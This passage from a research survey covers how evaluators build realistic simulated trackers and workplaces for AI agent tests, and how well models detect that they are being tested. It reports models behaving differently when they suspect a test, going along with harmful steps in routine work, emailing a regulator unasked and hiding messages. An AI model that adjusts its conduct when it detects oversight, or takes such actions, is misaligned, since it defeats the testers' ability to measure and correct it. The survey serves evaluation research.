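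With the older settings, the detector flagged 55.2% of records. With the new ones, it flagged none. It found 137 faults in the older companies, mainly these:

- Every customer had the same number of related records, such as tickets (40 cases).
- Timestamps were evenly spaced (33 cases) or all identical (21 cases).
- Text was missing (23 cases).
- Categories occurred in almost equal proportions (13 cases).

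Sentences were also repeated too often. In one very large company, the call transcripts contained 74,167 turns of speech built from only 42 sentences, the most common of which appeared 2,936 times. The new version of that company has 19,794 different utterances. The most common still appears 631 times, which could be normal for "thanks, bye" but would look strange for a sentence about an invoice.

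These faults are likely in any program that fills a tracker with a simple loop, and most are easy to search for. An agent with API access could find evenly spaced timestamps with a few lines of code. The detector's list is therefore useful to other builders even if they don't trust the scores.

The scores are weak evidence of realism because the generator and the scorecard take their reference values from the same table. If the table sets the share of urgent tickets at 8%, the generator makes about 8% of tickets urgent and gets a high score, and it would score just as high if the true share in real companies were 20%. Gruenbaum and colleagues present the shared table as an advantage because it stops the generator from drifting away from the targets, which it does. But three of the 13 targets are estimates for which they found no source, and three others specify only the general shape of a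 distribution.

The older settings were also a low baseline, with uniform or fixed record counts, simple timestamp patterns and a small stock of repeated text. The developers used the two instruments to decide what to fix next, so the rise to 99.1 reflects repairs to faults they knew about. They also changed some of the checks, because early versions had measured random noise in small companies, and then rescored everything with the final version.

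They score the generator on a seed that they never used in development, to guard against tuning it to particular companies. The worst company on that seed scored 91, and the detector again flagged nothing. Using a new seed is a reasonable precaution, but it doesn't protect against tuning to the scorecard.

Most of the 23 companies had too little data to score single fields, relationships or concentration. Their overall scores must come mainly from timing and text, and 99.1 is almost exactly the average of those two rows. The targets cover support tickets, sales, calls, customers and the timing of events, but not the distribution of engineering issues, so a Jira project could have an absurd mix of bug reports and feature requests without lowering the score.

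Gruenbaum and colleagues say that a clean report from the detector doesn't prove that the data are indistinguishable from a real company's. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026) also states that no real company is paired with the generated one. A builder would learn more from counting the same properties in even one real private tracker than from gaining another point on the scorecard.

### How agent tests fill their trackers

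Most agent tests use far smaller trackers than Era's. *TheAgentCompany* (Xu, Song and colleagues, 2024) simulates a software company and includes 175 tasks. The company runs on open-source programs: GitLab for code, Plane for issues and planning, and a chat program in which language models play the employees. Some of the text in these programs comes from real software projects, and co-authors with experience in the relevant jobs wrote the rest. When a task needed something the company didn't have, they imported or created it.

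This took 20 people more than two months and about 3,000 hours, including the work on tasks and scoring. The real material has the benefits of copied discussion, but a model may remember it. One task, for example, uses JanusGraph, a public project. If builders working task by task add data mainly where a task requires it, the agent may be able to work out where to look from an unusually detailed thread. Xu and colleagues describe how they filled the systems and report the number of tasks but not the number of issues, so it is hard to judge how much unrelated discussion surrounds the important threads.

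DTap, a simulated workplace by Chen and colleagues, includes imitations of GitHub, GitLab and Jira that an agent can use. A tester can load a whole GitHub environment from one structured file, and scripts add the data for each task. To create background data, the developers sample attributes to build a profile of each user and then generate material that fits it, such as personal email threads. The description of the GitHub environment doesn't give the number of issues or pull requests, although the customer service description lists 100 customers and 500 orders. The GitHub tools let an agent read and write issues, pull requests and comments. Their main arguments don't include a file or line for a comment, so an agent apparently can't attach a review comment to a particular line. DTap is meant to test whether attackers can manipulate agents, which may not require a long project history.

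*Copy-on-Write Scoring* (2026) gives exact counts for a Plane workspace used in agent tests:

| Item | Number |
|---|---|
| Projects | 3 |
| Members, including one account for the agent | 7 |
| Labels | 26 |
| Work items (Plane's name for issues) | 63 |

One project has 32 work items, and the other two have 16 and 15. Each item has a description, labels, a priority and assignees, which is tidier than most real trackers. An agent could read all 63 in a few minutes. That may be enough to test whether it can update an issue correctly. In a misalignment test, a suspicious item would be hard to hide, since it would be more than 1% of the company's recorded work. A builder who can produce only 63 issues could explain the small number by making the project a few weeks old or mentioning that the team recently moved from another tracker.

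Flynt's OrgForge falls between these and Era, with tickets that have comments and pull requests that have reviews, but no code beneath them.

*The Conversations Beneath the Code* (2026) proposes recording real discussions instead of generating them. Experienced engineers, designers and product managers would work in their usual roles at a fictional company for several weeks, while software recorded all their channels with their consent. They would have actual code to disagree about, and because the company was fictional, there would be no trade secrets to protect. Patterns such as how often a reviewer forgets to reply would come from the participants' own behavior, so nobody would have to set them.

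The proposal is mainly about training data. It describes the cost only as "substantial" and suggests starting with a few pilot projects. For someone building tests, a few weeks would also be too short to produce an issue that has been open for three years or a maintainer who left long ago. The recorded weeks could serve as the project's recent history, with generated threads covering earlier years, but the two parts would have to match in style.

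## Can people or models tell that a discussion is fabricated?

A program like Era's detector can find evenly spaced timestamps, but a tracker that passes that check may still look wrong to a reader. Researchers have asked software engineers to judge individual bugs, and AI models to judge transcripts of other models at work, but tests in which anyone judges a whole tracker are hard to find.

### What human judges saw

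Pham, Phan and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Synth*, made bugs by deleting the code inside functions or classes, having a model rewrite it, and keeping the versions that failed a test. They then asked 11 people with Python experience to tell these bugs from real ones taken from GitHub issues. For each bug, participants saw the faulty code, the fix, the error log and a short description. They gave 377 answers:

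| | Labelled "real" | Labelled "synthetic" |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs | 125 | 68 |
| Synthetic bugs | 101 | 83 |

The participants were right 208 times (55.17%), compared with about 189 times expected from tossing a coin. They judged 45% of the synthetic bugs and 35% of the real ones to be synthetic, so they had only a slight ability to tell them apart. Pham and colleagues suggest that people recognised genuine bugs reasonably well, because they got 64.77% of those right. But participants called 60% of all the bugs real, which raised their score on real bugs and lowered it on synthetic ones.

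Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote all the descriptions, including those of the real bugs. The participants never read anything written by the people who reported the bugs, so the experiment tested the realism of the bugs, not the realism of issue text.

The test in *SWE-at-Scale* included issue text, which a model had written for each generated bug. Three engineers with at least three years' experience compared each generated issue and its patch with a real pair from SWE-bench Verified, and chose the pair they would be more likely to encounter in real software development. The majority chose the generated pair in 55.9% of cases, and in 61.2% for a second version of the system, which plans each bug in words before changing the code.

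If the engineers had seen no difference, they would have chosen the generated pair about half the time. A score well above 50% is therefore as much a sign of a visible difference as one well below it. With the second version, someone who labelled the pair the engineers preferred as the fake would have been right 61.2% of the time. That is better than the participants in *SWE-Synth* did when they were trying to spot fakes, though choosing between two items is easier than labelling one.

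The question also favours typical issues. A crash on an empty folder sounds more likely than a crash that happens only on one person's computer in October, but real trackers contain both. A generator that writes only typical issues could win every comparison and still produce a tracker without any strange reports. The engineers also judged the issue and the patch together, so they may have based their choices mostly on the code.

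### Separating the task from its surroundings

Souly and colleagues designed their study to separate suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. They simulated both everyday tasks from their own staff's Claude Code sessions and situations in which the model could sabotage AI safety research.

Three of Anthropic's models then read pairs of transcripts in random order and decided which was more likely to come from a test.

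| Transcripts in the pair | What differs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Real session and simulated session with the same kinds of everyday task | Environment | Most models did worse than chance, and the best was right 62% of the time |
| Sabotage scenario in the original Petri tool and in the improved simulation | Quality of the simulation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked the original Petri as the test 74% of the time |
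| Real session and simulated sabotage scenario | Task and environment | All the models identified the sabotage scenario more often than not |

In everyday tasks, the simulated environment showed few signs of being fabricated. In the sabotage scenarios, the models often cited the sensitivity of the situation or the high stakes as the reason for their choice. A more convincing tracker would do little to prevent that.

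The pairs also differed unintentionally in which model wrote them. All the real sessions came from Sonnet 4.5, while the simulated ones came from whichever model was judging. Differences between the models' writing styles may have affected the answers, and could explain why some models did worse than chance. A model that does clearly worse than chance is detecting a difference but misinterpreting it.

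Souly and colleagues also counted how often models mentioned, unprompted, that they might be in a test. Across all scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 36.3% of cases when it reasoned before answering and in 26.5% when it didn't. For a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 17.1% and 12.7%. OpenAI's GPT-5 never mentioned it, but the researchers could not read GPT-5's reasoning. Mentioning a test doesn't necessarily mean that a model believes it is in one, since the models often raised the possibility, carried on with the task and later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real.

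### Newer models are harder to fool

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, from September 2026, tests two ways to make simulations more convincing. In critique refinement, the simulating model drafts its next message or tool response, and a copy of the model under test explains what looks artificial about it. The simulator revises the draft, and the copy chooses the version that looks more like real use. In the main experiment, four drafts each went through this process twice, and the copy then picked the best of the four. The second method, called DISH, runs the model under test inside real developer software, such as Claude Code, and intercepts its requests so that the simulator can answer them.

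The model under test ranks a simulated transcript and a real one by realism. The measure is the realism win rate, the share of pairs in which the model ranks the simulated transcript higher. If the model couldn't tell them apart, the rate would be about 50%.

| Model under test | Standard simulation | With critique refinement | Standard, coding only | With DISH, coding only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
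| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | 9% | 21% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | 1% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | 2% | 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | 0.1% | 3% |

Both methods helped, but every model still judged most of the simulations less realistic. With DISH, only the improvements for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were statistically significant. Many of the simulated scenarios were more dramatic than ordinary use, which may have made them easier to detect. The researchers therefore took the opening message from each of 50 real Claude Code sessions, simulated the rest, and compared the result with the original session. Even then, neither method alone raised the win rate for Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8 to 20%.

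These two models therefore recognised the simulation in more than 80% of pairs with an everyday task, while the best model in the study by Souly and colleagues reached 62%. The simulations and questions differed, so the newer models' ability may not explain the whole gap. Still, a simulation that fooled models in 2025 may not fool current ones.

A builder could try critique refinement on generated threads by asking a copy of the model under test what looks artificial about a review and then revising it. In experiments with Sonnet 4.6, revising one draft repeatedly improved realism much more than writing several drafts and picking the best. But the revisions pulled the simulation away from the scenario the researchers had planned. With GPT-5.5, a score for how well the simulation followed the plan fell from 0.88 to 0.73 out of 1. Only about 9% of GPT-5.5's critiques took the purpose of the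 test into account, compared with 49% for Opus 4.8. If the builder has planted a comment about a disabled safety check, a model asked what looks artificial may suggest removing it, so the planted facts should stay fixed during revision.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, measured how well 12 models separate tests from real use. Their collection has 413 transcripts from tests, including 13 benchmarks, and 333 from real use. After each transcript, a model answers up to five questions, such as whether the interaction probably came from a benchmark or from a live product. The score is the share of answers that point to a test:

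*P*(eval) = (*v*<sub>1</sub> + … + *v<sub>K</sub>*) / *K*

Here *K* is the number of questions, and *v<sub>k</sub>* is 1 if answer *k* points to a test and 0 otherwise. The researchers summarise each model's performance as an AUROC, the probability that a random test transcript scores higher than a random real one, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest, and newer models from the same company did better than older ones.

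Li and colleagues also found that judgments of realism depended on which model had written the real transcripts. Six models each judged transcripts that the six had produced in real use, and which model wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores. All six rated Claude Opus 4.5's transcripts the most like real use. Writing style explained more of this effect than the users' tasks did, and the effect remained after the judging model rewrote up to nine of the last messages. These transcripts are conversations with assistants, so the result may not apply to issue comments. If it does, the choice of model to write a tracker could affect how realistic it seems, and a builder who tries only one model would not see the difference.

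### Which cues give a test away

Singh and Chaudhary (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale*, asked six small open models to classify prompts as tests or real use and explain their answers. Another model sorted the explanations into types that earlier researchers had defined:

- **Formatting:** the prompt has a rigid layout or formal wording, as in a multiple-choice question.
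- **Artificial inputs:** names look invented for the occasion, such as a mock website or an oversimplified variable name.
- **Memory:** the model recognises a known benchmark, such as SWE-bench.
- **Reasoning about purpose:** the model concludes that someone wants to measure a particular ability.

Formatting and artificial inputs made up over 90% of the reasons that models with fewer than 5 billion parameters gave. For the largest models, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, they made up about 60%, and memory and reasoning about purpose made up about 35%. Models may not know or state their real reasons, and the larger models that people usually test may use other cues.

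Removing suspicious wording only partly helped. Singh and Chaudhary took 200 prompts that the models confidently classified as tests and had another model replace the phrases that seemed to cause this. The models then classified an average of 48% of them as real use. When the researchers also altered the models' internal activity to suppress the idea of a test, the share rose to about 70%. A builder testing a model through a company's API can't alter its internal activity.

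Tidy formatting can also mislead a model. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested open models on prompts whose format and purpose varied separately. Some looked like benchmark questions but came from real use, and others were tests in casual language. Several models that had done fairly well on ordinary transcripts did no better than guessing on these prompts. One version of Google's Gemma 2 fell from an AUROC of 0.676 to 0.508. Such models label anything that looks like a benchmark question as a test. They might also label real issues that follow a template as tests, so a model's suspicion doesn't prove that a thread looks fake.

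A model can suspect a test even when the issue text is real. *EvalDetectBench* includes transcripts from a small version of SWE-bench, whose issues are real. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 pointed to a test in more than 89% of its answers when Li and colleagues asked where these transcripts came from, but in at most 5% when they asked about the motivation behind them. GPT-5.4 apparently treated the transcripts as practical problems in a test setting. It may have memorised the benchmark or recognised its task format.

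Suspicion is particularly hard to measure in a software project, because people talk about tests all the time. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) describes a search for signs of suspicion in the visible output from 1,680 runs. The broader of its two word lists included "simulated" and "mock environment", and most of the matches were ordinary language about the task, such as references to simulated services. A model can repeat "the mock server fails this test" from an issue without suspecting that the issue is fabricated, so a person or another model has to read each match in context.

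None of these studies varies only the text of issues or code reviews, and studies that do are hard to find. In *Improving Evaluation Realism*, the simulator's messages, tool responses and choice of events could all change at once. Yang and colleagues varied the issue text alone in *SWE-smith*, but they measured its value for training, not whether it made models suspicious. We therefore don't know how much suspicion a badly written review thread causes.

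### Does suspicion change what a model does?

Telling a model that a situation is real or hypothetical can change its behaviour. Nayan and colleagues gave one small open model 2,587 pairs of prompts that differed only in this respect. The model refused outright in 16.5% of cases when told the situation was real and 10.7% when told it was hypothetical. In the hypothetical cases, it mostly gave ambiguous answers in place of those refusals, and it clearly carried out the request about as often (11.4%, compared with 11.2% in the real cases).

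They then gave 35 open models harmful requests in four different framings and compared the answers with those to the original requests. Of the 140 comparisons, 21 showed a significant change. Calling the situation hypothetical raised compliance by 30 percentage points in one model. Saying it was real lowered average compliance from 18.0% to 12.2%, and saying someone would grade the answer lowered it to 13.2%.

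Models therefore became more cautious both when told that the situation was real and when told that it was a test. But these models were told explicitly, and an agent that infers it from an odd comment may react less strongly. Li and colleagues cite more direct evidence from studies in which altering a model's internal signals of being tested changed its behaviour on safety tests.

Making a simulation more realistic also changes behaviour, but suspicion may not be the reason. In *Improving Evaluation Realism*, critique refinement increased concerning behaviour in Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and reduced it in GPT-5.5. The refined scenarios were less blunt and developed more gradually. Sonnet 4.6 went along with harmful steps within routine work, but had refused when the standard simulation made the harm obvious. In the standard simulations, GPT-5.5 had taken drastic steps nobody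 asked for, such as emailing a regulator, when it found clear wrongdoing and had no one to report it to. The more realistic scenarios did not put it in that position. Because the models were responding to different events, their behaviour might have changed even if none of them had suspected a test.

Some researchers' results suggest that what happens in a scenario matters much more than how richly the builder furnishes it. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026), in *Propensity Inference*, varied 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces and collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. They measured how often a model did something that people would disapprove of, such as hiding a message, and fitted this equation:

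*P*(unsanctioned action) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b* − *c*<sub>1</sub> − … − *c*<sub>12</sub>))

The number *b* sets the starting rate, and each *c* is the effect of one feature. A feature that doubles the odds would raise a rate of 1% to about 2%, or a rate of 33% to 50%. The features with the largest effects were:

- giving the model a goal
- creating a conflict between its goal and what people wanted
- telling it not to act in ways people would disapprove of
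- telling it to act independently or to consult people

Another feature was whether the workplace contained a lot of material irrelevant to the task, similar to what background issues add to a tracker. Its effect was not among the largest. This result and the sabotage scenarios of Souly and colleagues suggest that a builder with limited time should first make sure the task is plausible and the instructions are right.

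Järviniemi and colleagues varied the amount of irrelevant material in their workplaces, not its quality. Their models mostly handled emails, workplace messages and security alerts, and had no repository they could use to check whether a comment was true. Background threads are also meant to hide the planted comment among others. If they do this well, they affect whether the agent finds anything suspicious, but an average over many scenarios may not show that effect.

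### One project with three trackers

An experiment could settle much of this by giving an agent the same repository and the same task with three different trackers:

| Tracker | What the agent finds |
|---|---|
| Real | The project's own issues and pull requests |
| Generated | An invented thread for each real one, with the same dates and about the same length |
| Empty | No threads at all |

The project has to be private or newer than the model's training data, because otherwise the model may remember the real threads. The researchers would replace people's names consistently in the code history and both sets of threads. They would also have to remove references such as "#41" from the commit messages in all three versions, since these would point to nothing in the empty tracker. The task should come from an instruction outside the tracker. It could ask the agent to look for related discussion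 first, which makes sense in all three versions.

The researchers would record which threads the agent opened, whether it mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test, and what it did. Afterwards, they could show the model a real thread and its generated version and ask which is real. If the model can tell them apart when asked but is no more suspicious during the task, the remaining flaws in the text may not matter much.

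Comparing a real tracker with an empty one would show whether discussion matters. If it doesn't, builders could leave it out unless the test needs it. If it does, comparing the real tracker with a generated one would show how much is lost by using generated text. A generated tracker might do worse than an empty one, since many small projects have no issues, but few have review comments about code that never existed.

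A fourth version could use the same generated comments but attach many of them to the wrong revisions, to test whether checking comments against the code is worth the effort. If agents didn't become more suspicious, builders could skip much of that checking, at least for background threads.

The experiment would need many runs. Suppose an agent mentions a test in 15% of runs with the real tracker. The researchers would need about 250 runs with each tracker to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 25% at the usual 5% significance level, and about 900 to detect a rise to 20%. These runs should cover several projects, because one project may have an unusual tracker. Differences in misbehaviour would be even harder to measure. Järviniemi and colleagues typically saw no unsanctioned actions in the first versions of their scenarios.

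The researchers could show developers the same threads, complete with diffs, and ask whether each one was real and, if they thought it was fabricated, which comment made them think so. Developers who can run the code might find contradictions that a quick reading would miss, so it would be worth testing them with and without access to the repository.
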